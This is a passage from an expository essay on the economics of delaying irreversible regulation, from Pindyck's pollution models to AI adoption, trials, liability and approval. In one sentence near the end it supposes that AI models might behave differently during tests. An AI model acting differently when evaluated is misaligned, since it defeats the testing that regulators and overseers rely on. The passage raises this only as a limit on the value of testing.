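Pindyck acknowledges that an all-or-nothing rule exaggerates the case for delay, so he also lets the government choose the size of a single permanent cut. Each further ton costs more to eliminate than the last. The first costs $5,000, and ending all emissions still costs about $2 billion. Without uncertainty, the government would start with a tiny cut once θ passed $12. With a σ of 0.045, it waits until θ is $17 and then cuts emissions from 300,000 tons to about 111,000. Uncertainty therefore makes the cut later but larger. Once σ exceeds 0.063, the best single cut eliminates all emissions, and the earlier formula applies again.

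If the government can instead tighten the rule gradually, each ton of emissions has its own threshold, equal to the ordinary threshold for that ton times γ/(γ − 1). With α at 0 and σ at 0.2, the government should cut the first ton when θ reaches $24 and the last when it reaches about $40, instead of cutting them all at $32. It can therefore start sooner, but it should still do nothing when θ is $20 a ton. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour ending practically all emissions at that value.

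Pindyck simulated gradual cuts with α at 0.01, running 10,000 random paths of θ for each level of volatility from 0 to 0.15. Without uncertainty, the government immediately cuts emissions from 300,000 tons to about 70,000 and then reduces them gradually to zero. Higher volatility makes the first cut smaller and raises average emissions after twenty years. The mean time to reach zero emissions is longer than the median, because in some runs θ takes a very long time to rise far enough.

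### Damage that rises faster than pollution

The formula for θ\* assumes that each ton does the same harm however much pollution there is, but later tons often do more harm than earlier ones. Pindyck also modeled yearly harm as θM² and concluded that the threshold falls as the stock M grows, but that uncertainty still raises the threshold by the same multiple.

This derivation was wrong. It treats A as a constant, but the boundary conditions give a formula for A that contains M, which changes as long as emissions continue. Framstad (2011), in *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, showed that the value function cannot have the form Pindyck gave it when harm is quadratic. He also gave a complete proof for the case in which every ton does equal harm, so the formula for θ\* and the $32 threshold still hold.

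In *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics*, Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck (2011) corrected both of Pindyck's published papers. They explained the "subtle error" behind the incorrect closed-form solutions and showed how to solve the problems numerically. *Essays on Environmental and Computational Economics* (2008), a doctoral thesis at North Carolina State University, had already found that these problems have no closed-form solution.

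The correction matters most for the second paper (2002), whose main model combined quadratic harm with random movements in both θ and M. Pindyck concluded from this model that, in his base case, a government should adopt a rule only if its benefits are more than twice its cost, whatever the current stock. That conclusion came from a faulty formula, so it does not support the multiple of 2 in the simpler model. The correction does not affect the two-period calculations, which do not use the formula.

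### Does more uncertainty always mean more delay?

In all of Pindyck's versions, greater uncertainty raises the threshold. He argues that this is because adopting the rule commits society to a whole future path of emissions, while waiting a day adds only one more day of emissions. The same reasoning applies to gradual tightening, because even a small cut is permanent.

Other economists have found exceptions. In one of Pindyck's variants, θ is fixed and the stock of pollution, M, moves randomly. He assumed quadratic harm because random movements in M would otherwise not change the expected benefit of cutting emissions. He solved it numerically, with a K of $4 billion and shocks of the same typical size at every level of pollution. Saphores (2002), in *Environmental Uncertainty and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, pointed out that such shocks can push the stock below zero, which is physically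 impossible, and solved the model again with a floor at zero. The table gives the stock, in millions of tons, at which the government should act. In this version, σ measures the size of the shocks to the stock.

| Volatility σ | Permanent pollution (δ = 0), Pindyck | Decaying pollution (δ = 0.02), Pindyck | Decaying pollution (δ = 0.02), Saphores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.48 | 11.08 | 11.08 |
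| 1.0 | 6.74 | 13.05 | 13.04 |
| 2.0 | 9.59 | 16.47 | 15.66 |
| 4.0 | 16.21 | 25.75 | 18.50 |

With the floor, uncertainty still delays adoption, but by less. The threshold is 10.67 million tons without uncertainty and never rises above 21.33 million, however volatile the stock becomes.

Saphores then let the shocks grow in proportion to the stock. Pindyck had expected his basic results to hold under this kind of change, but they did not. At low volatility, the threshold may rise or fall. At high enough volatility, it drops to zero and the government should act immediately. Shocks of the same size at every stock add equally to expected harm with and without the rule, so they give no reason to adopt it. But when shocks grow with the stock, continued emissions also make the future stock more volatile. Because harm rises with the square of the stock, the expected benefit of the rule keeps growing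 while its cost stays the same.

Uncertainty about the trend can also favour earlier action. In Pindyck's model, the government knows α, the expected growth rate of harm. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) studies a government that knows only that harm is either growing or shrinking at a given rate, and has to infer which from the path of θ. The government should adopt the rule once it is confident enough that harm is growing, and the confidence required increases over time. In the paper's numerical results, more random noise in θ delays adoption on average, as in Pindyck's model, but a steeper possible trend in either direction makes adoption earlier.

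Whether a government should wait therefore depends on the kind of uncertainty about a hazard, not just the amount. Noise around a known level of harm favours delay. The government may have reason to act sooner if it is uncertain whether harm is growing quickly, or if the activity itself makes the future more volatile.

### The assumptions behind the threshold

The model assumes all the costs of a rule are sunk. If companies could recover part of K after repeal, adopting early would be less risky. Pindyck accepts that complete irreversibility may be too extreme an assumption, but he thinks environmental laws such as the American Clean Air Act commit society to years of spending it cannot recover.

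The estimate of harm also moves smoothly. To get from $20 to $32, θ must pass through every value in between, so a government that watches closely can't miss the threshold. The rule takes effect the day θ reaches it. A catastrophe that struck without warning would do its damage while θ was still below the threshold, and a slow legislature would have to start work well before θ got there. A government that planned to regulate frontier AI once the evidence of danger became strong enough would be relying on gradual warning and a quick response.

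As in the wilderness example, information about the harm arrives at the same pace whatever the government decides, so an early rule does not stop it.

Finally, Pindyck's model has only one regulator. Emissions cannot move abroad after the regulator adopts the rule, and no other government's decision changes the rule's costs or benefits, so it can choose the date without considering what other governments will do.

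## Which weighs more, sunk compliance costs or irreversible harm?

In Pindyck's model where policymakers can freely choose when to act, sunk costs favoured delay and permanent damage was no extra reason to hurry. Other economists have built models, mostly of climate policy, in which either kind of irreversibility can change the decision. Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, summarise the usual finding that sunk costs often have a larger effect than irreversible damage, which favours looser controls at first. This finding can reverse when pollution brings a catastrophe closer.

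### Sunk equipment against lasting gas

In climate policy, much of the sunk cost is what companies spend on equipment for cutting emissions, known as abatement capital. The lasting harm comes from greenhouse gas that stays in the air for centuries.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, compares sunk compliance costs with irreversible harm in a two-period model. Society chooses its emissions and abatement spending, learns more about the cost of warming, and chooses again. As in Ulph and Ulph's model, it can't remove gas from the air in the second period, and it can't quickly get rid of its abatement equipment either. Both constraints can affect the first choice. According to Pindyck, the net effect depends on how fast the gas decays compared with how fast the equipment wears out, and on the expected benefit of abatement.

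In *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), Kolstad compared the size of the two effects using an adapted version of DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the world economy. His version covers twenty ten-year periods, during which society gradually learns whether warming is a "big" or a "little" problem. The build-up of gas had no significant effect on the best policy. The sunk equipment had a small effect, which made the best near-term controls looser.

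The reason is that temperature responds slowly. Although the gas is long-lived, a society that has emitted too much can correct the mistake by emitting slightly less in later decades. It never wants negative emissions, so being unable to take the gas back doesn't constrain it. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* also suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. This makes sense if sunk costs are the main worry, because a tax that will lapse commits people to less.

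Fisher and Narain (2003), in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, defined both irreversibilities differently. They called abatement capital sunk if its owner can't turn it back into other goods, and greenhouse gas irreversible if it doesn't decay. They also let the risk of damage depend on the amount of gas in the air. Sunk capital reduced the best first-period investment in abatement, while gas that doesn't decay and risk that depends on the amount of gas each increased it. In their numerical results, sunk capital had a stronger effect than either of the other two.

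These results are less independent than they look, because Fisher and Narain took their functional forms and parameters from DICE, as Kolstad had. In the original DICE, damage rises with the square of the temperature change, so there is no threshold at which it suddenly becomes much worse. Both studies share this assumption, so they can't show how the results would change if there were such a threshold.

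Pindyck also points out that emitting gas that stays in the atmosphere can matter even if nobody will ever want negative emissions. If each further cut in emissions costs more than the last, a society that emits freely today may later have to make a cut twice as deep, at more than twice the cost. It therefore has a reason to start cutting early.

### Studies that rank them the other way

Narain and Fisher had reached the opposite ranking four years before their paper on endogenous risk, in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (1999). They modelled many periods, with investment in equipment that could not be recovered, greenhouse gas that stayed in the atmosphere, and a possible catastrophe. They cited an estimate that 13 to 18 per cent of the carbon dioxide people emit will remain in the air for several thousand years. "Loosely speaking", they wrote, the accumulation of gas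 affected the optimal level of emissions more than the investment in equipment did.

However, nobody in that model can act on new information, because the only new information is the catastrophe itself, which permanently reduces welfare to zero and leaves nothing to decide. This removes the main argument for a loose early policy. The models also differ in other ways, but the absence of learning probably explains much of the change in ranking.

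Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, objected that Kolstad's model treats abatement equipment as a ceiling on emissions, when companies with clean equipment could still emit more by producing more. They instead assumed that companies can't resell the equipment. They kept Kolstad's ban on negative emissions and let the harm from pollution fluctuate randomly, as in Pindyck's model.

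Their answer depends on the cost of the policy. If abatement is cheap, society can pollute more today than it would if everything were reversible, because it can adopt the policy later. If abatement is expensive, the option to adopt later is worth less, and society should pollute less today. Their calibrated model gave the second result, and they concluded that ignoring irreversibilities may lead to too much pollution. An expensive rule can therefore be a reason for restraint even before it is adopted, which is easy to miss if the analysis covers only the timing of adoption.

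### A catastrophe that nobody can influence

Harry Clarke and William Reed showed in 1994 that the risk of a catastrophe does not necessarily favour early action. In their model, consumption produces a pollutant that accumulates, and a catastrophe may occur at any moment and permanently end all welfare. The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that the catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet done so.

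In Pindyck's explanation of their result, society should accept more pollution now if the hazard rate is constant, because pollution doesn't affect when the catastrophe comes and people may not live to suffer the later effects of today's emissions. If the hazard rate rises steeply enough with the stock of pollutant, society should pollute less, because this tends to delay the catastrophe. If the hazard rate rises only slowly, the risk of catastrophe can justify either more or less pollution.

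A short calculation shows why. Let h be the hazard rate, V the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy, and d the yearly harm that one more ton of pollution does directly. The ton also raises the hazard rate by h′. With an interest rate r and a decay rate δ, the present cost of the ton in a steady state is

(d + h′V) / (r + δ + h)

The hazard rate in the denominator works like a higher interest rate, because society may not reach any given future year. The term h′V is the expected loss from making the catastrophe more likely.

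Suppose that d is $1, r is 0.04 and the pollution never decays. With no risk of catastrophe, a ton of pollution costs $25. A constant hazard rate of 0.02 lowers this to about $17. If the ton also raises the hazard rate, so that h′V is $0.50, the cost returns to $25. If h′V is $2, the cost is $50.

When V is very large, a tiny h′ is enough for the effects to cancel. If the catastrophe would destroy a future worth $100 trillion, the ton has to raise the yearly hazard rate by only one in 200 trillion. But if h′ is zero, V drops out of the formula.

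Narain and Fisher note that both the pollutant and the capital in Clarke and Reed's model are fully reversible. The catastrophe is the only irreversible element, but it gives no reason for restraint unless restraint makes it less likely.

### Tipping points

A tipping point is a level of pollution or damage beyond which a system changes abruptly. The change may be permanent or may show hysteresis. *The Economics of Tipping Points* explains that with hysteresis, undoing the original cause isn't enough to restore the old state. A lake that turns murky at a certain level of fertiliser may stay murky until the level falls far below that point.

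Pindyck's survey describes a 1996 model by Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel in which a disaster strikes as soon as the stock of pollutant reaches an unknown critical level. The best policy is strongly cautious and keeps the stock within a fixed range. Similarly, larger random swings in a fish population are a reason to catch less when the population is small enough for a bad year to wipe it out, although such swings have no clear general effect on how much people should catch.

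Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, compare the tipping point with the level of damage at which a government finds it worthwhile to act. Their case is the Asian carp, which spread north through the Mississippi and could reach the Great Lakes through the Illinois waterway. The conventional wisdom is that nobody could eradicate the carp once they were established there. Measures against them have large sunk costs, which raise the level of damage at which acting is worthwhile. The government acts in time if this level is below the tipping point, but otherwise the carp establish themselves first.

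Saphores's version of Pindyck's model illustrates how this could happen. With decaying pollution, the government should act at 10.67 million tons if there is no uncertainty and at 13.04 million if the volatility σ is 1.0. If there were a tipping point at 12 million tons that the government had left out of its calculation, it would act in time without uncertainty, but with uncertainty it would pass the tipping point while waiting for better information. A government that knew about the tipping point would count the loss from crossing it and act earlier, unless the sunk cost exceeded that loss.

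In their later paper, Sims and Finnoff add uncertainty about when the invasion will cross the tipping point. They consider both a critical level of damage and a random event as the trigger. They argue that disputes over environmental policy may persist because people disagree about how irreversible the damage is and mean different things by "precaution".

### Sudden accidents

Oil spills don't give the gradual warning that Pindyck's basic model assumes. Dikos and Sgouridis write in *Double Hull Phase-In in the Maritime Industry* that about 3 per cent of tanker accidents account for 95 per cent of the oil spilled in such accidents. After the Exxon Valdez spill off Alaska in 1989, the United States required new tankers to have double hulls and set 2015 as the deadline for converting or retiring the old ones.

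Dikos and Sgouridis first applied Pindyck's model to this rule with accidents left out. They calculated that a government should wait to adopt the rule until its benefits reach between 2.59 and 10.18 times its cost. They then added accidents that increased the stock of spilled oil by a fixed amount at random times, and assumed that adopting the rule would end them. This lowered the required ratio to 2.16. They concluded that a regulator who neglects extreme events will act too late.

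The comparison between these ratios doesn't support that conclusion. The higher figures come from the version of Pindyck's model with quadratic harm and two kinds of uncertainty, whose formula he and his colleagues later corrected. The lower figure comes from a different model, in which only the stock of oil is uncertain. In that model, the required ratio is

1 + 2θ(βE + λμ) / (Kγr²)

where λ is the expected number of accidents a year and μ is the amount of oil each one spills. The other symbols have the same roles as in Pindyck's model. More frequent accidents raise the top of the fraction and, because they lower γ, also reduce the bottom. They therefore make the required ratio higher.

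The conclusion is right for another reason. Accidents lower the *stock* of oil at which the government should adopt the rule. In an invented example, ordinary spills add 1 unit of oil a year, K is 12,500, r is 0.04, and θ and σ are both 1. Without accidents, the government should act when the stock reaches about 10.5 units. If an accident that spills 5 units happens once every ten years on average, it should act at about 7 units. The required ratio of benefit to cost rises from about 3.5 to 6.8, but the benefit grows by even more.

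Most of that growth comes from higher expected pollution, not from suddenness. The accidents raise expected pollution from 1 unit a year to 1.5, so the rule has more to prevent. Pindyck warns against confusing the two effects, because the possibility of a catastrophe usually increases a policy's expected benefit. Isolating the effect of uncertainty requires holding that expected benefit fixed.

### Later climate models

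Economists have since built tipping points into DICE-type climate models. In some of these, crossing an unknown temperature threshold permanently changes how the climate behaves, and each year's emissions affect the chance of crossing it. Early cuts reduce that chance, a benefit that Kolstad's version left out.

Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2023), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, priced carbon emissions with methods from financial economics, which treat emission cuts partly as insurance against bad outcomes. They found economic support for the Paris Agreement's warming targets, which call for much stricter early policy than "wait and learn". Their model also uses the climate science of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's sixth assessment report, so we can't tell from its results how much of the support for stricter policy comes from the treatment of risk.

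In climate policy, the early finding that sunk costs weigh more holds when damage is slow and smooth, but it weakens as the link between emissions and catastrophe grows stronger. The strength of that link is an empirical question, and Pindyck complained in 2006 that the studies including catastrophes had "more or less assumed" them instead of inferring them from evidence.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a legislature can adopt a safety rule for frontier AI models now or later. The choice involves both sunk compliance costs and possible irreversible harm. The numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

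| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| K | Sunk cost of the rule | 10 |
| p | Chance that the technology is dangerous | 0.2 |
| a | Chance of harm during the wait, if it is dangerous | 0.05 |
| b | Chance of harm after the wait, if it is dangerous | 0.3 |
| D | Size of the harm | 500 |
| q | Chance that the wait reveals the truth | varies |

The rule stops all harm from the day the legislature adopts it. There is no discounting, and harm during the wait doesn't alter later choices. In particular, the legislature learns nothing from that harm, which is unrealistic but keeps the formula simple.

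Adopting the rule now costs 10. Never adopting it costs p(a + b)D, or 35, so a legislature that had to choose between these two options would adopt it now.

If the legislature waits, it first bears an expected harm of paD, which is 0.2 × 0.05 × 500 = 5. What happens next depends on the news:

- With probability qp, it learns that the technology is dangerous. It adopts the rule and pays 10.
- With probability q(1 − p), it learns that the technology is safe and pays nothing.
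- With probability 1 − q, it learns nothing. It still adopts the rule, because the expected later harm, pbD, is 30 and the rule costs 10.

The expected cost of waiting is therefore

paD + [qp + (1 − q)]K = 5 + (10 − 8q) = 15 − 8q

This is less than 10 only if q is above 0.625. In general, the legislature should wait only if

q(1 − p)K > paD

The left side is the expected saving from finding out in time that the rule is unnecessary, and the right side is the expected harm during the wait. In the terms of the wilderness example, the quasi-option value is 8q and the loss from delay alone is 5. If the wait is certain to reveal the truth, the value of waiting is 8 − 5 = 3.

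The left side can't exceed (1 − p)K, which is 8, because information can save at most the cost of an unnecessary rule. The right side grows with D without limit. It reaches 8 when D is 800, and above that no amount of learning justifies waiting.

As in the filter example, the chance of later harm, b, doesn't affect the decision, because a late rule would stop that harm just as well as an early one. (If b were below 0.1, a legislature that learned nothing would no longer adopt the rule, and the formula would change.) So evidence that AI will be very dangerous in ten years is not by itself an argument for adopting a rule today. It becomes one if part of the harm could happen during the wait, or if a late rule would work less well or might never pass.

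The hazard during the wait matters much more:

| Chance of harm during the wait, if dangerous (a) | Expected harm during the wait | Wait only if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.625 |
| 0.08 or more | 8 or more | Never wait |

The decision also depends on how much of this harm an early rule would prevent. If the rule stopped only half of the harm during the wait, the loss from delay would be 2.5 instead of 5, and the legislature should wait if q is above 0.3125. If the rule stopped none of it, any chance of learning would justify waiting. This last case corresponds to Clarke and Reed's constant hazard rate. The harm is still 500 and permanent, but the legislature can't avoid it by acting sooner.

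Dividing both sides of the rule by a shows that the legislature should wait only if q, the chance that a one-year wait reveals the truth, is more than 12.5 times a, the chance of harm during that year if the technology is dangerous. If q is 20 per cent and a is 1 per cent, the ratio is 20 and waiting is better. If faster development doubles a without speeding up the research, the ratio falls to 10 and the legislature should act now.

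The same reasoning explains Kolstad's result, because another decade of emissions in his model did little damage that later cuts couldn't offset. Calling a harm irreversible may be a good reason to assign a large D, but it doesn't establish how likely the harm is during the wait, whether the proposed rule would prevent it, or how soon anyone will know.

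## Do we learn about AI's dangers by waiting or by deploying it?

In the worked example, a legislature should wait only if the wait is likely enough to reveal whether the technology is dangerous. That information could come with time alone, which is called learning by waiting, or only from developing or deploying the technology further, which is called learning by doing. The environmental models mostly assume learning by waiting. But if people discover AI's dangers mainly by using AI, a government that restricts its use also delays the discovery, and much of the reason for caution disappears.

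Economists who study this problem usually ask when society should adopt AI rather than when a legislature should regulate it. Delaying adoption generally requires regulation, so waiting in their models often means regulating now.

### When time alone brings the news

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. From then on, every sector that uses the technology suffers damage each year. Sectors switch back if they can, but each has a probability η of being stuck. Schools, for example, may be unable to give up language models even after finding that they harm learning.

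Let μ be the chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year, however many sectors use the technology. Each quiet year is therefore good news, and μ falls according to Bayes's rule:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

If μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 0.05, μ drops to 13 per cent after ten quiet years and 3 per cent after forty.

When the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch once

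Q_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are the sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The yearly damage is δ times the new technology's output. The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector, multiplied by the present value of what the sector would then lose.

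In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set ρ at 4 per cent, g_O at 2 per cent, μ at 20 per cent and η at one half. A disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive, and δ ranges from 1 to 5 across sectors. If the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, it should take about 40 years to reach every sector. Under the formula, no sector adopts it for the first 18 years, and half have adopted it by year 35.

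In a sector with a δ of 3, the expected loss on the right side starts at 96 per cent of a year's output, and the gain starts at zero because the two technologies are initially equally productive. By year 35, the expected loss has fallen to about 23 per cent of the old technology's output, and the gain has risen to match it.

Expected damage is proportional to μ, and μ keeps halving as years pass without a disaster. Each time μ halves, society can tolerate roughly twice as much damage, so adoption starts slowly and then accelerates.

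Some of the delay comes from assuming that the new technology starts out only as good as the old one. If it were 10 per cent better on the first day, the first sectors should switch in about year 10 instead of year 18, but the last should still wait until about year 39.

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a technology that grows faster should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Its damage grows with its capabilities, and the output lost to a short delay is small compared with fast-growing future output. At 3.8 per cent growth, the first sectors switch in about year 9, and full adoption takes almost 60 years.

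This result depends heavily on what happens in the distant future. A stuck sector with a δ of 3 would suffer net damage that grew at 3.8 per cent a year for ever. Discounted at 4 per cent, that damage has a present value of 1,000 times the sector's current yearly output. At 2.6 per cent growth, it is about 143 times. The result reverses if the damage stays constant as the technology improves. Faster growth then justifies faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker at both growth rates. Acemoglu and Lensman think proportional damage fits AI better, since a more capable system can do more harm when someone misuses it.

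In the model, a single number, λ, determines both how soon a disaster would come and how fast society learns. People run no experiments and become more confident that the technology is safe only when another year passes without a disaster. That year counts as equally strong evidence even if the technology has become far more powerful in the meantime.

### Restricting use by sector

Private firms adopt too fast in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, a firm bears the square root of the damage to society, so a firm in a sector with a δ of 4 acts as if δ were 2. Every sector would then switch by about year 30.

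Firms in different sectors may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Disinformation made with AI could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so a sector that ought to adopt last may adopt first. A tax on using the technology would correct both the speed and the order of adoption if the government could set the right rate for each sector, but that takes detailed knowledge of the damage. A uniform tax slows adoption without changing its order.

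Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a simpler policy, which they call a regulatory sandbox. The government bars the sectors with the largest potential damage from using the technology until a set date and lets the others decide for themselves whether to use it. They prove that some policy of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone. Adding a uniform tax can improve the outcome further. They see an approach similar to the sandbox in the European Union's AI Act, which puts stricter rules on "high risk" uses such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

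Sector rules work well for dangers that arise when a firm uses AI. They do less to prevent the dangers that frontier safety frameworks address, because someone who wants a model's help to make a biological weapon does not belong to a regulated sector.

### When only use brings the news

Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of adoption for simplicity, but they also think people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much the results depend on this assumption.

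His model has two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. As before, μ is the chance that AI is harmful. If it is, and society deploys AI at a share x of full use in the first period, society discovers the harm with probability x. Society therefore finds out for certain whether AI is harmful if it deploys AI fully, and learns nothing if it doesn't deploy AI at all.

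Suppose first that society can withdraw AI after bad news. Deploying it fully is then worth

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b

where β is the weight that society gives to the second period. This is better than never deploying AI if

μ < (1 + β)b/(d + βb)

(The manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff implies a plus.) A society that expected to learn nothing would deploy AI only if μ were below b/d, which is a stricter condition.

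In a hypothetical case, AI brings a benefit (b) of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage (d) of 4 per period, and both periods count equally. Without learning, society should deploy AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. With learning by doing, the limit rises to 40 per cent. At 27 per cent, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.08, but the second has an expected value of 0.73 because society stops deploying AI if it learns that it is harmful.

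Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", his name for evidence that arrives without any deployment. The table shows what fraction of full use society should allow in the first period. In the last two rows, lab learning is certain to reveal the truth before the second period.

| How society learns | Harm is 20 per cent likely | Harm is 27 per cent likely |
|---|---|---|
| It learns nothing | All | None |
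| By deploying AI, which it can withdraw | All | All |
| By deploying AI, which it cannot withdraw | Two thirds | 45 per cent |
| In the laboratory, and it can withdraw AI | All | None |
| In the laboratory, and it cannot withdraw AI | None | None |

Learning by doing always strengthens the case for deploying AI early if society can withdraw it later. If society can't, the effect depends on what it would have done without the prospect of learning. That prospect is a reason to hold a third back at 20 per cent, where society would otherwise have deployed AI everywhere, and a reason to try some at 27 per cent, where it would have deployed none. The case for delay is clearest in the bottom row, where mistakes are permanent and evidence arrives whether or not AI is deployed. Acemoglu and Lensman assume something close to this.

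Even in the case that favours deployment most, the highest acceptable chance of harm (μ) in this model is no more than twice as high with learning as without it. If the damage would be 1,000 times the benefit, learning raises that limit from 0.1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. A longer future would raise the multiple because the lesson would stay useful for longer, but a catastrophe would then also destroy more.

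Climate economists had already encountered this problem. David Kelly and Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1999 that people can learn more about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gas if they emit more of it now, because a larger effect is easier to distinguish from natural variation in temperature. Cutting emissions therefore slows learning about whether the cuts were necessary.

However, the extra gas stays in the air, so a society that learns from its emissions that warming is severe has also made the warming worse. An experiment that could end in a permanent catastrophe is worse still, because that result would come too late for anyone to use, like the catastrophe in Narain and Fisher's model. Gans's reversible case assumes that the damage stops when society stops using AI. That is plausible for a faulty chatbot that a company runs on its own computers, but a company can't recall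 a model that people have already downloaded.

### Trials, approval and liability

A limited trial is a way of learning by doing with fewer people exposed. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer that can first release an AI system to n people out of a population of N. The chance that this trial produces useful information is

(n/κ)^α

until n reaches κ, the number of people needed to be sure of learning something. If α is one half, a trial with a quarter of κ has a one in two chance of success. If α is close to zero, a tiny trial is almost as good as a large one. Their definition of a trial includes red-teaming, in which experts deliberately look for ways to make a system do harm.

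An unregulated developer runs too large a trial and releases the system too readily, because it considers only the harm to itself. Developers may also be more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot observe what they believe. Guerreiro and colleagues compare three remedies: making the developer pay for the harm that occurs, taxing it in advance for the harm the regulator expects, and capping the size of the trial before deciding whether to approve full release.

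| Remedy | Developer and society agree about the risk | Developer is privately more optimistic | Developer cannot pay for all the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for actual harm | Best outcome | Wrong trial size, released too readily | Wrong trial size, wrong release decision |
| Tax on expected harm | Best outcome | Wrong trial size, right release decision | Trial too large, right release decision |
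| Limited trial, then approval | Best outcome | Best outcome | Best outcome |

Liability fails with an optimistic developer because a developer who expects no harm doesn't expect to pay damages. The regulator could in theory adjust the tax for each developer's optimism, but developers would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A single tax rate gets the final decision right, since the regulator can tax away all the revenue from a harmful system, but developers with different beliefs will run trials of different sizes. A cap and an approval decision work even if the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs.

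Regulators already allow limited deployment in other fields. Since 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has let firms test new financial products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have followed. Self-driving cars have gone through similar trials in restricted areas.

Guerreiro and colleagues judge the "best outcome" by society's beliefs, which they assume the regulator shares. If the developers are right and the regulator is too pessimistic, requiring approval will keep useful systems off the market. They also assume that the developer can reverse a release, so a trial never does permanent damage. They acknowledge that a real approval system would need large public investment in computing and expertise.

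Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, ranks the policies in nearly the opposite order. His model has two competing technologies, and people learn whether either is harmful mainly by using it. He finds that liability does at least as well as a tax on a technology known to be harmful, that the tax does at least as well as a ban on using it, and that a ban on research is worst.

A harmful technology may improve until its benefits exceed its harm. Suppose each advance adds 10 to its yearly benefit and its yearly harm is 15. Using it produces a net loss of 5 after one advance but a net gain of 5 after two. A ban removes any reward for making the second advance. Liability keeps that reward and, unlike a tax on known harm, also makes firms allow for harm that nobody has proved yet. If the harm were 25, however, the technology would still produce a net loss of 5 after two advances,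 so a ban would sacrifice no net benefit. Gans accepts that very large harm strengthens the case for prohibition.

The two rankings conflict partly because everyone in Gans's model holds the same beliefs about the risk. Even in his model, liability works only up to a point, because developers and users can't be made to pay more than the technology was worth to them. The case for regulating after the fact is therefore strongest for harm that companies expect, can pay for and can stop, and weakest for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer and that the developer thinks will never happen.

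### Shipping to learn or testing first

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an interviewer that he thinks AI's risks are real but that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn", as Guerreiro and colleagues report. A 2023 open letter, which Gans quotes, instead asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and to use the time to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit.

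Whether we learn more by waiting or by deploying depends on the danger. Gans argues that laboratory tests can reveal a system's direct effects but may miss those that depend on how people adapt to it. For instance, generative AI may demotivate students by making it harder for schools to assess them, but over a longer period it may also give them new ways to learn. A short test could not show which effect will dominate. However, experts can test without giving the public access whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen, while the clearest evidence from wide release would be an attack.

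Suppose that, in the worked example, the legislature can learn whether the technology is dangerous only from its use. If everyone uses it for a year, the chance of finding out is 80 per cent and the expected harm is 5. If only a tenth of people use it, the chance is 40 per cent and the expected harm is 0.5. The rule still costs 10.

| Course | Expected harm during the year | Expected cost of a later rule | Total |
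|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now | 0 | – | 10 |
| Wait, with full release | 5 | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| Wait, with a limited trial | 0.5 | 6.8 | 7.3 |

The trial has the smallest total loss unless withholding the technology from everyone else for a year adds a loss of more than 1.3. This is because the trial provides half the information with a tenth of the exposure. If it provided only a tenth of the information, its total loss would be about 9.9 and full release would be better. The comparison assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users. If one malicious user is enough to cause a disaster, a trial is much safer only if the developer chooses its participants carefully.

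We can observe some of these quantities. The case for shipping would be stronger if developers kept finding serious problems after release that thorough tests had missed, if those problems appeared only among very large numbers of users, and if developers usually fixed them before they did lasting damage. The case for testing first would be stronger if tests predicted most of the problems that appeared in use, or if small trials found nearly as many as full releases. Requiring incident reports would make these comparisons easier.

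Testing would be less useful if models behaved differently during tests, and less safe if a model could cause damage outside the test. A pause would be less useful if researchers needed access to more capable models to study their dangers. Even then, learning would require building those models, not selling them to the public.

A long record of harmless releases would be weaker evidence for either side than it seems. It would show that earlier models were safe enough as people used them, but it would not reveal a danger that first appears at a higher level of capability. Developers would still have to test each more capable model for such dangers, and a law requiring those tests before release would produce information that a government could not get by waiting.

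## Should a regulator cap the speed of development rather than choose a date?

Most of the models so far cover when a rule should start. A rule can also limit how fast a technology advances while evidence comes in. The limited trial in the worked example was a simple case of such a rule. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends this approach to many steps and to a regulator that knows less than the company it regulates.

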